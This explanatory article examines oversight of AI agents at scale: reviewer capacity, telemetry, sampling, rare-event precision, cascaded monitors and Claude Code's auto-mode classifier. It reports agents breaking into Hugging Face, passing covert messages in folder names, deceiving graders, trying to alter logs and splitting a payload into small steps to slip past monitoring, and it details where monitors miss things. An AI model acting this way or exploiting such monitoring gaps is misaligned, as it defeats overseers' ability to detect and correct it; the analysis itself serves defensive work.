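# Human oversight of AI systems that act faster than people can review: alert aggregation, sampling and the limits of monitoring

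## Too few reviewers: the stages of a monitoring pipeline

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor what the system does, judge whether it is acceptable and step in when it is not. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and the large AI developers practise some form of it on their own models. Oversight is fairly simple when a system answers one question at a time and a person reads each answer, but it is much harder with AI agents.

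*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, defines an agent as a large language model plus the software that runs it in a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out with a tool, the result goes back to the model, and the loop repeats. Each step is an action, such as a command, a file change or a web request. An agent's whole run on a task is a session, though some authors call it a "trajectory" or "rollout". A session can include hundreds of actions with no person involved between them, and a company can run thousands of sessions at once.

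### Why people cannot read everything

In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published some of the most detailed figures on how much AI agent activity people review. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automated system flags roughly 100,000 session transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person. In June, Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reported that people saw roughly 30 summaries a week, so the number has grown, but it is still tiny compared with the number of transcripts flagged. These figures are Anthropic's own measurements.

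Software development as a whole shows the same growth. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that GitHub, which hosts most of the world's code, received about one billion commits (saved changes) in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026. Inside Anthropic, human code review had become the bottleneck.

A single incident can produce more text than a team of investigators can read. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluation organisation METR had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. METR used AI systems for much of the reading and spent roughly $400,000 on them, according to Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026).

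Many deployments are still small enough for people to follow. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Problems begin when an organisation runs many more agents but keeps the same review practices.

A hypothetical company runs agents that complete 10,000 sessions a day of 200 actions each, or 2 million actions. It employs 10 reviewers, who read what the agents did and judge it. Each reviewer spends 12 minutes on a session and reads 40 in an eight-hour day, so the team reads 400 sessions, or 4% of the total. On average, one session in 10,000, or one a day, contains a serious violation, such as an agent using credentials without permission. Reading every session would take 2,000 hours a day, the work of 250 reviewers, but the team has only 80 hours.

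This example is optimistic about how much people can review. A reviewer who spends twelve minutes on 200 actions has 3.6 seconds for each, which is closer to skimming than studying. Anthropic's billion decisions a month come to more than 30 million a day, about sixteen times the example company's volume if a decision is roughly one action. Yet far fewer cases reach people at Anthropic than the 400 sessions a day in the example.

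*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors are costly, states the general condition. Let V be the number of outputs that need accountable review in a period, L the reviewer time that one output takes at the depth the institution requires, and C the reviewer time available. Substantive review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C.

For the hypothetical company, V × L is 10,000 × 0.2 hours, or 2,000 hours, which is 25 times the capacity C of 80 hours. Training, better tools and hiring all raise C, but the paper argues that they cannot raise it as fast as AI-assisted output can grow. L will probably rise too. Anthropic found that the 99.9th-percentile stretch of uninterrupted work in its coding tool grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and longer stretches leave more to read.

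V depends partly on how reliable the agents are and how well anyone can tell which of their outputs need review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a comparison of two systems only 0.3 points apart in autonomous accuracy. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Even the lower figure is far more than the 4% that the hypothetical company's reviewers can handle.

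In practice, an organisation can then either show people fewer sessions or give them less to read about each one. Most use machines to do both.

### The six stages

Between an agent's work and a decision to intervene, the record typically passes through six stages.

1. Recording turns the agent's activity into telemetry, the machine-made record of its tool calls, outputs, reasoning text, and network and account activity.
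2. Scoring takes the telemetry and gives each action or session a number for how suspicious it looks; an automated monitor, often itself a language model, does this and issues an alert when the number passes a set threshold.
3. Grouping takes the alerts and combines those that seem to belong together into cases, each of which a reviewer opens as a single item.
4. Summarising takes a case and the telemetry behind it and produces a short account for a person to read.
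5. Human review takes that account, along with any telemetry the reviewer chooses to open, and produces a judgement about whether a violation occurred.
6. Response takes the judgement and produces an intervention, such as stopping the agent, revoking its access or undoing its changes, or else a decision to leave it alone.

In terms of the inequality, scoring and grouping reduce V, and summarising reduces L. Each does so by leaving information out.

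Working systems can repeat or combine these stages. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* sets out the layers of the system OpenAI described in October 2026. Lightweight classifiers look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then examines the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and if it flags something, an investigating agent goes through the wider context and reconstructs the sequence of events. Human responders receive an alert only when the evidence suggests a need to intervene, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* explains. This system scores activity more than once, and its investigating agent does much of the grouping and summarising that the list above treats as separate stages.

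Cost limits monitoring from the first stage of the pipeline. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) uses the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. If the bank logs every model call, reasoning step and tool use, storing and processing the logs becomes impractically expensive, and other firms hold some of the data anyway. Real-time checks add computing costs, and experts in the field must still judge what the checks flag.

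Srikumar and Nguyen also respond to the objection that companies should confine agents to restricted environments with limited powers instead of monitoring them. They agree that such limits are useful, but point out that designers can only build barriers against failures they foresee, and that monitoring is meant to catch the rest. The argument is sound, but it assumes that a monitor can recognise failures that its own designers did not foresee.

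### Measuring a monitor

The base rate is the share of all sessions that contain a real violation. For the hypothetical company, it is one in 10,000, or 0.01%. Recall is the share of real violations that the monitor or reviewer catches, and a violation that isn't flagged is a miss. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real violations.

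Suppose engineers test a monitor on 8,050 sessions, 50 of which contain violations. The monitor flags 40 of those 50 and 160 of the 8,000 harmless sessions. Its recall is 40/50, or 80%, and its false positive rate is 160/8,000, or 2%. Its precision is 40/200, or 20%, so four out of five alerts are false alarms. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the monitor, and it falls steeply when violations are as rare as one in 10,000 sessions.

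In ordinary operation nobody knows how many violations the stream contains, so nobody can calculate recall from it directly. Engineers can get around this by inserting known violations, called seeded test cases, into the stream to see whether the monitor or the reviewers catch them.

### Checks before and after the action

Timing matters as much as accuracy. A blocking check must finish before the software acts, while an after-the-fact check runs once the action or session is over. Anthropic uses both. A monitor checks all of its agents' actions on the platform before they are executed, usually within seconds, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system examines the transcripts afterwards and sends about 50 cases a week to people.

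At the same blocking rate, the hypothetical company would see about 43 blocked actions a day, few enough for its reviewers to look at every one. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that individual agents rarely misbehave. A rate of one block in 47,000 actions is consistent with that claim, but it is equally consistent with a monitor that misses a great deal of misbehavior.

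A person can serve as a blocking check too. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes the approval gate, now the usual safety measure in agent software, in which a classifier picks out risky actions and the agent pauses until a human approves or rejects them. At the hypothetical company, a gate on every action would require each reviewer to handle about seven actions a second. The gate therefore has to be selective, and the paper treats choosing what to send to reviewers as a problem of allocating limited human attention. A gate that stops too much can do worse than one that stops less, because people start to approve everything. The paper's results come from modelling on scored data, so they show how this could happen but do not measure how often it does.

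After-the-fact checks avoid the pause, but their results come late. OpenAI's monitor covered around 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with a lag of about 30 minutes, according to a Help Net Security report on an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, a risk score can appear after colleagues have merged the agent's code into the shared codebase.

### Oversight saturation

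When V × L exceeds C and an organisation neither slows its agents nor adds reviewers, the review procedure usually continues anyway. Reid and colleagues call this oversight saturation. Agents act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can follow, and human review becomes a formality as reviewers come to trust the automated output or tire of repeated requests. They warn that saturation can go unnoticed for a long time before any particular failure gets through.

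If a manager at the hypothetical company told the 10 reviewers to clear all 10,000 sessions, each session would get just under 29 seconds. By evening the queue would be empty, and a person would have approved every session. The count of completed reviews would look excellent, so the company might not notice the problem until a violation did visible damage.

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes the same decline in terms of two rates: G, at which agents generate decisions that need approval, and H, at which a person can meaningfully verify them. While G is no higher than H, reviewers engage with each decision. As G rises above H, they have less time for each one, and when G is far larger, approval becomes a formality based on proxy signals. At the hypothetical company, G is 10,000 sessions a day and H is 400. Software developers who supervise agents already commonly rely on such proxies.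 *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that they mostly skimmed, using the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done and test results as a proxy for correct code. It regards these habits as necessary adaptations to the workload rather than laziness.

The best evidence that time pressure produces leniency comes from outside AI. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Reviewing patents is very different from reviewing agent logs, but the research suggests that reviewers with less time per item may become more lenient, which an organisation would miss if it looked only for a growing backlog.

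Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations set a maximum load per reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, delay the agents, pause the low-priority ones or bring in more reviewers. They also recommend tracking how long reviewers spend on each item, how often they overrule an agent, and how many seeded errors they catch. The share of seeded errors caught is the most direct test of whether review still works. It is hard to say how many organisations are already saturated because, as Reid and colleagues acknowledge, real-world data on agent failures remain scarce.

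### Losses along the pipeline

A pipeline that sends reviewers only what they have time to read can prevent saturation at the human stage. But software then makes most of the judgements about what matters, and it can drop a violation before anyone sees it. Losses also compound across stages. If recording, scoring, grouping, summarising and human review each preserved 90% of the violations that reached them, the whole pipeline would catch 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At one violation a day, the hypothetical company would miss about 150 a year.

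So at every stage it matters what information is lost and whether anyone could tell. Published figures seldom show either. According to Infobae, Anthropic uses coverage, latency and escalation rate to measure its monitoring. None of these is recall, which the company tests separately with synthetic attack transcripts, a form of seeded test case. But GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* observes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. Outsiders can therefore learn something about one stage but very little about the whole pipeline.

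Sampling can uncover some of these losses. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity cleared by its first screen to the next layer, which may catch what the screen missed. Its frontier training runs and internal coding traffic, however, skip that screen and go straight to the AI reviewer. Sampling cannot uncover actions that were never recorded, because they left no telemetry to sample.

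## What gets recorded and what never reaches the monitor

A monitor works only from telemetry. Some of it comes from the software that runs the agent, and the rest comes from the systems around the agent: the network, the services where it has accounts, and the host (the computer that runs its commands).

| Source | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and results | The command or request the agent issued and the reply it received | Effects that do not appear in the reply, such as what a script did later on another machine |
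| Reasoning text | The plan the model wrote down, often with its purpose | Anything the model did not write down |
| Messages to other agents | Text that passes through the official messaging tool | Messages that agents leave anywhere else |
| Network logs | Destinations, times and volumes of traffic | Usually the content, which is mostly encrypted, and the final destination if traffic goes through a relay |
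| Account logs | Which credential did what, and when | Who was using the credential |
| Host logs | Programs run, files changed and privileges gained on a machine | The purpose of those steps, and anything on machines the organisation does not control |

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved several of these gaps. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes agents that had no direct internet access but could reach Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages. They left each other messages in the names of folders they created there. In a log of tool calls, such a message appears only as a request to create a folder. Agents also exploited flaws in Artifactory to make it fetch outside pages, so a network log from their isolated environment would have listed only connections to a permitted internal server. Until early July, many workloads shared one Artifactory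 credential, so an account log alone could not have distinguished one agent from another.

The agents' reasoning text was more revealing. OpenAI found that models that tried to deceive the automated graders of their tasks were very explicit about it in their reasoning. Some tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. This is reassuring, but searching the logs is a poor way to find an attempt that succeeded.

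Collecting logs from several sources helps because they can contradict each other. If a host log contains a program that nothing in the tool-call log accounts for, something is wrong, even if neither log looks suspicious on its own. Since the incident, OpenAI has been extending its monitoring of accounts and networks across its research systems and adding host sensors that detect attempts to gain privileges.

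### Truncation, redaction and retention

Even where a source exists, engineers rarely keep everything it produces. Large software companies dealt with this problem long before AI agents. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google followed requests through its data centres, where one web search could involve thousands of machines. A trace records all the work done for one request and consists of spans, one for each unit of work. For an agent, a session corresponds roughly to a trace and an action to a span.

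Dapper left out most content for privacy. It stored the name of the procedure one program called on another, but not the data passed between them. Developers could add their own notes, up to a size limit for each span. This was enough to find slow servers, which was Dapper's main purpose. An agent log designed the same way would show that the agent read a file, but not which file or what was in it.

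Size limits are a particular problem for agents because their tool results can be very long. If a recorder keeps only the first 2,000 characters of each result, a password near the end of a long file will be missing from the telemetry, even though the agent has read it. Some tools discard whole traces. The standard sampling software from OpenTelemetry, an open-source telemetry project that many companies use, counts the traces it drops for being too large. With agents, those would tend to be the longest sessions. OpenAI found that the longer its models worked on a task, the more likely they were to probe their environment, so a size limit could remove the sessions most in need of review.

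Systems delete old telemetry when its retention period ends, regardless of its content. Google's engineers wanted Dapper traces to stay available for at least two weeks and weighed any extra detail against the cost of storage. Two weeks is a short time for investigating what AI agents did. OpenAI's agents posted their first message on Artifactory on 12 May, and the alert that led to the company's main response came on 19 July. With a two-week limit, investigators starting that day could not have read anything from before 5 July.

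### Sampling at the start or at the end of a trace

Google also discarded most traces entirely. When Dapper recorded every request in a web search cluster, average response time rose by 16.3%. When it recorded one request in 16, the slowdown was within experimental error, and the first production version recorded one in 1,024. A further round of sampling then limited what reached central storage. The software converted each trace's identifier into a number between 0 and 1 and kept the trace if the number fell below a set threshold. Every span of a trace has the same identifier, so the software kept or discarded each trace whole.

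Sigelman and colleagues argue that such low rates are acceptable because in a busy service, any notable pattern that appears once will appear thousands of times. A rare violation, unlike a slow database, does not recur that often. If the hypothetical company kept one session in 1,024, it would store about ten of its 10,000 daily sessions. With one violation a day, it would record one about every 1,024 days, or nearly three years. Google's engineers saw a similar problem in services with little traffic and began moving to adaptive sampling, which aims for a fixed number of traces per unit of time and so keeps a larger share when traffic is light. This would not help to record a rare violation in a busy stream.

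Dapper's method is now called head sampling. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* explains that the software decides as early as possible whether to keep a trace, typically from its identifier and a target percentage. Head sampling is simple and efficient, but it cannot guarantee that every trace with an error is kept, because the software decides before the error occurs. Tail sampling postpones the decision until the software has all or most of the trace. Engineers can then choose to keep every trace with an error, every slow trace, or a larger share of traces from a newly deployed service.

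Tail sampling needs more computing resources than head sampling. The software must hold traces in memory while it waits, which can take dozens or even hundreds of machines. OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026) adds that all the spans of a trace must reach the same instance of the collecting software. If the sampler cannot keep up with the volume, it may have to fall back on cruder methods. For a company monitoring agents, this could happen during a burst of agent activity, when the telemetry would be most useful. Some very large systems use head sampling to cut the volume and then tail sampling to choose among what remains.

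The default settings do not suit agents either. According to Grafana's *otelcol.processor.tail_sampling*, the documentation for one widely used version, the software waits 30 seconds after a trace's first span, then keeps or discards the trace. An agent will rarely finish 200 actions in that time, so if each session is one trace, this happens before most of the session has taken place. Engineers can lengthen the wait, but that uses more memory.

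Even if the sampler waits longer before deciding which sessions to keep, engineers still have to decide what it should look for. An agent that uses a colleague's credential without permission may get a quick and successful reply, so a rule that keeps only errors and slow requests would discard the session. To keep it, engineers would need a rule that detects credential misuse, and the sampler would then be doing the monitor's job with less information than the monitor has.

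Many companies do not need to sample their agents' telemetry. OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling at 1,000 or more traces a second, and says it may be unsuitable at tens of small traces a second or fewer. The hypothetical company starts about one session every nine seconds. *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability*, a guide from the open-source tracing project MLflow, recommends against sampling agent calls at any volume. Slowdown from logging is also less of a concern, since a model usually takes seconds over each step and writing a log entry takes far less time.

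Agent traces are large, but at 20 kilobytes of text per action, the company's 2 million daily actions would produce only 40 gigabytes, a small fraction of the terabyte of sampled traces Google was producing each day in 2010. If the recorder saved everything the model read before each action, including the whole session so far, the total would be about 100 times larger. Srikumar and Nguyen's warning about the cost of full logging applies more strongly in that case, but a recorder can avoid most of the cost by saving only the new text at each step.

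### What later stages cannot restore

A theorem called the data processing inequality sets a limit on every stage after recording. Let X be what the agent did, Y the stored telemetry, and Z anything made from that telemetry alone, such as an alert, a summary or a reviewer's judgement. X leads to Y and Y leads to Z, written X → Y → Z. The theorem states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In words, Z carries no more information about X than Y does.

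The proof is short. One can split the information that Y and Z together carry about X in two ways:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z).

The term I(X; Z | Y) is the information Z adds about X once Y is known, which is zero because Z came from Y alone. The term I(X; Y | Z) is the information Y adds about X once Z is known, and it cannot be negative. So I(X; Y) is at least as large as I(X; Z).

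If the hypothetical company's recorder keeps the name of each tool but not the details of the request, an agent that logs in with its own credential leaves the same telemetry as one that logs in with a colleague's. Using only that telemetry, even a better monitoring model or a more careful reviewer could not tell the two sessions apart.

A later stage can still make the remaining information easier to use. The inequality limits what a reader with unlimited time could extract, but the company's reviewers have 12 minutes for 200 actions. A summary that puts one unusual login in its first line may be more useful to them than the full log, even though the summary contains less information.

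The limit also applies only if everything in Z comes through Y, and investigators can sometimes find a separate record. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own break-in, and that OpenAI's server name had turned up in its investigation. Hugging Face's records helped establish what had happened. An organisation cannot count on having such records, because many violations don't affect anyone else who keeps logs.

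Engineers should keep the original telemetry and store summaries separately. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a design in which one component only adds to a permanent record and another derives summaries from it. If a summary turns out to lack something, engineers can rebuild it from the record, which would be impossible if they had overwritten the original. Stored telemetry also becomes more useful as monitors improve. After the July incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning text of past training runs with better methods and found that probing of infrastructure had increased during one of them.

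### Gaps in coverage

Some activity produces no telemetry that a monitor can use. An engineer at the hypothetical company might run an agent on a laptop through a personal account, and nothing would reach the company's systems. A team might switch monitoring off for a test and forget to turn it back on. Agents might also communicate through a channel nobody thought to watch, as OpenAI's did with folder names. In that case, Artifactory had evidently logged some of the requests, since investigators could later date the messages. But the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the messages' significance.

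Gaps like these are hard to measure from inside the monitoring system. Sigelman and colleagues could not determine exactly how many of Google's programs supported tracing, because a program that generates no traces is invisible to Dapper. They estimated that nearly all did, and occasionally checked for services whose owners had turned tracing off. A company with agents needs an independent count to compare with its telemetry, such as the number of model calls on its supplier's bill. This would expose unmonitored agents on the company's account, but not those on the engineer's personal account.

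A high coverage figure can also hide where the gaps are. OpenAI's 99.9% figure refers to internal coding traffic, whereas the July incident came from research workloads, which had not been the focus of its reasoning monitors. Suppose the hypothetical company monitors 9,900 of its 10,000 daily sessions, and the other 100 are security tests that account for half of all violations. It can truthfully report 99% coverage even though half of its violations, about 180 a year, occur in unmonitored sessions. Each unmonitored session is 99 times as likely to contain a violation as a monitored one.

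This pattern is plausible because the reasons for exempting a workload often make it riskier. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity evaluations with some safeguards disabled to measure the models' full capabilities. The company now aims to monitor the reasoning of every workload in which a model has access to tools. Reporting coverage separately for each type of workload, along with the agents' level of access, would be more informative than an overall average, which can hide a small but dangerous group.

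### What Article 12 requires

The EU's AI Act sets a legal minimum for logs, but only for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, and to helping both the provider monitor the system after its release and the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

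Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the level of traceability must be appropriate to the system's purpose. The article does not mention reasoning text, tool calls or sampling, so providers of high-risk agents must work out for themselves which events are relevant.

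These duties do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment sets their start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

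*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors will not satisfy the article where people and AI systems work together. Many serious failures there come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody properly carried out, and system logs do not capture either. It is uncertain whether regulators will read the article's "relevant" events so broadly. Whatever the law requires, an organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers are effective has good reason to record what each reviewer opened, for how long, and what they decided.

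## Automated scoring: filters, thresholds and rare events

Some monitors are language models that receive an agent's telemetry along with instructions and output a rating or a verdict. Another kind of monitor is the activation probe, a very small classifier that takes the agent model's internal activations as input. Running the probe takes almost no extra compute because the agent model has already computed those activations.

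Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. For each token j of a text, the model produces a list of numbers xⱼ, its activations. The simplest probe multiplies them by learned weights w and averages over all n tokens:

s = σ((1/n) Σ w·xⱼ + b).

Here b is a learned constant, and the function σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Engineers choose a threshold τ, and the software raises an alert if s is greater than τ.

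Averaging works badly for long records. If one action in 200 is a violation, the other 199 dilute its effect on the score. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long texts with probes that use the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average. But with a maximum, one meaningless spike can set off an alert. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced this problem at Anthropic by averaging over 16 neighbouring tokens at a time. The same trade-off applies to any monitor that combines the scores of many actions into one session score.

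Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more harmless sessions. How many false alerts an organisation can accept depends heavily on how rare violations are.

### Precision when violations are rare

Let V mean that a session contains a violation and A that the monitor flags it. Precision is P(V | A), the probability of a violation given an alert. By the definition of conditional probability,

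P(V | A) = P(V and A) / P(A).

The numerator is the base rate multiplied by recall. The denominator covers every flagged session, whether it contains a violation or not. Writing β for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate gives Bayes' rule in the form that matters here:

precision = βr / (βr + (1 − β)f).

At the hypothetical company, β is 0.0001. Suppose its monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. On an average day it flags 0.9 real violations and about 100 harmless sessions, so its precision is about 0.9%. The table shows what happens at other false positive rates if recall stays at 90%, although in practice a stricter threshold would also lower recall.

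| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision | Reviewer hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.18% | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% | 20 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8% | 2.2 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 47% | 0.4 |

The team has 80 hours a day, enough for 400 reviews, so it can review every alert only if the false positive rate is at most about 4%. At 5%, the monitor would raise about 501 alerts. If the reviewers opened 400 of them in no particular order, they would see only 72% of the violations, even though the monitor had flagged 90%.

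Security researchers met this problem long before AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small computer network that produced a million log records a day, of which 20 came from two intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless records, only 66% of its alarms would be real. Lowering its detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system's usefulness far more than the detection rate does.

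Axelsson's argument applies to the company too. Raising recall from 90% to 100% at a 1% false positive rate would increase precision only from 0.9% to 1%, whereas cutting false positives tenfold would increase it to 8%. The monitor is still useful at low precision, because a flagged session is about 90 times as likely as an average one to contain a violation, and reading all 101 alerts takes a quarter of the team's day. But Axelsson worried that people who see almost nothing but false alarms start to ignore them, even when they have time to investigate every one.

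The same arithmetic makes an absence of alerts look more reassuring than it is. More than 99.99% of the sessions that the company's monitor clears are harmless, but so are 99.99% of all sessions, so the figure would be nearly as high for a monitor that never raised an alert.

A score of 0.9 can mean far less than a 90% chance of a violation if violations are rarer in use than in the training data. Suppose engineers train a monitor on equal numbers of violations and harmless sessions, and nine in ten of the training sessions that score 0.9 are violations. That score is then nine times as common among violations as among harmless sessions. At the company, harmless sessions outnumber violations by 9,999 to 1, so the chance that a session with that score is a violation is 9 in 10,008, or about 0.09%.

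### Scoring actions or whole sessions

A false positive rate means little until one knows what the monitor is scoring. Suppose it checks single actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of the harmless ones. If its errors are independent, the chance that a harmless session of 200 actions sets off at least one alert is

1 − (1 − 0.004)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55.

The company would get about 8,000 alerts a day, spread across about 5,500 sessions. To flag only 1% of harmless sessions, the monitor would have to misjudge no more than one harmless action in 20,000. In practice, false alarms probably cluster, because one unusual but legitimate task can trigger the same alarm repeatedly. The 8,000 alerts would then fall in fewer sessions.

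Scoring whole sessions avoids this multiplication and can reveal patterns that no single action shows. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes an OpenAI agent that met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including building a payload in small steps so that none looked suspicious. A monitor that scored each step separately could easily have passed them all. However, by the time a whole session can be scored, the agent has already acted.

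### Cascades

Running a capable language model on every action is expensive. A cascade reduces the cost by running a cheap check on everything and a costly one only on what the cheap check flags. If the cheap check costs c₁ per item, the costly one c₂, and the cheap check passes on a share e of the traffic, the average cost per item is

c₁ + e·c₂.

When one check follows another, their recall rates multiply, and so do their false positive rates. Suppose the company's first check catches 95% of violations and flags 10% of harmless sessions, or about 1,000 a day. Of the sessions it receives, a second check catches 95% of the violations and clears 90% of the harmless ones. Together they have 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the figures used above. The second check can remove the first one's false alarms but cannot recover a violation the first one missed, so engineers usually set the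 first threshold low.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much computation a cascade saved in a system that blocks attempts to get information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from Anthropic's models. In their first cascade, a small model screened all traffic and passed about 10% to a model that needed roughly three times as much computation. This setup used 5.4 times less computation than their previous single large classifier. However, updating the second model accounted for a threefold reduction on its own, so the cascade itself contributed less than a factor of two. Because the small model processed all traffic, it accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation.

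Replacing the small model with a probe removed most of that computation. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system used about one-fortieth of the computation of the original single classifier. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. Their system accepts the probe's verdict when its score is very low or very high, and calls a language model only for scores in between. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, and called the language model less than 10% of the time, though the error margins were wide.

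These savings did not visibly weaken detection. Testers found five serious ways around Anthropic's first cascade in 569,000 attempts, about the same rate as for the single classifier, and one way around the probe version in 198,000. These are too few successes to rank the systems, but they suggest that adding a first check that uses little compute need not badly weaken detection.

It is less clear how well the results carry over to agents. Both teams looked for particular dangerous subjects in text, whereas an agent's action is often a violation only if the agent lacked permission. A company that rents its model from a supplier may also be unable to run a probe, because it lacks access to the model's activations.

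### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published unusually detailed error rates for a cascade that checks agents. Its coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users to approve each command or file change. In auto mode, introduced in March 2026, a classifier makes most of these decisions before the action runs, so it is a blocking check.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and search, and actions the user has specifically allowed run without a check. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because developers can review and undo them through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

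The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages because they could lead the classifier to approve an action it should block. It withholds tool results because a file or web page might contain hostile instructions. This also removes useful evidence, so if an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier's input does not show whether the agent found the name in a search or made it up.

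When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input, the classifier became worse at judging overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The check has two stages, both of which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version Anthropic described. In the first, the model answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it answers yes, it rereads the same material and reasons through the case before deciding. Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions.

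| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Of the actions that the first stage flagged, the second cleared about 95% of the harmless ones and wrongly cleared about 11% of the overeager ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history.

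The 17% figure represents about nine misses in 52 actions. A sample that small is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic drew the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to recognise.

When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. If every action at the hypothetical company went through the classifier, its agents would have about 8,000 false denials a day, or less than one per session. The real number would be lower because many actions skip the classifier. Most false denials would lead only to a retry, whereas a false alarm in the company's pipeline takes up 12 minutes of a reviewer's time. After three denials in a row or 20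 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

Retries also give an agent more chances to get a dangerous action past the classifier. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of approval, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). Real attempts are not independent, and a classifier that has blocked a command will probably block it again. An agent that keeps changing its approach has a better chance than one that repeats the same command, although Anthropic instructs agents not to work around a denial.

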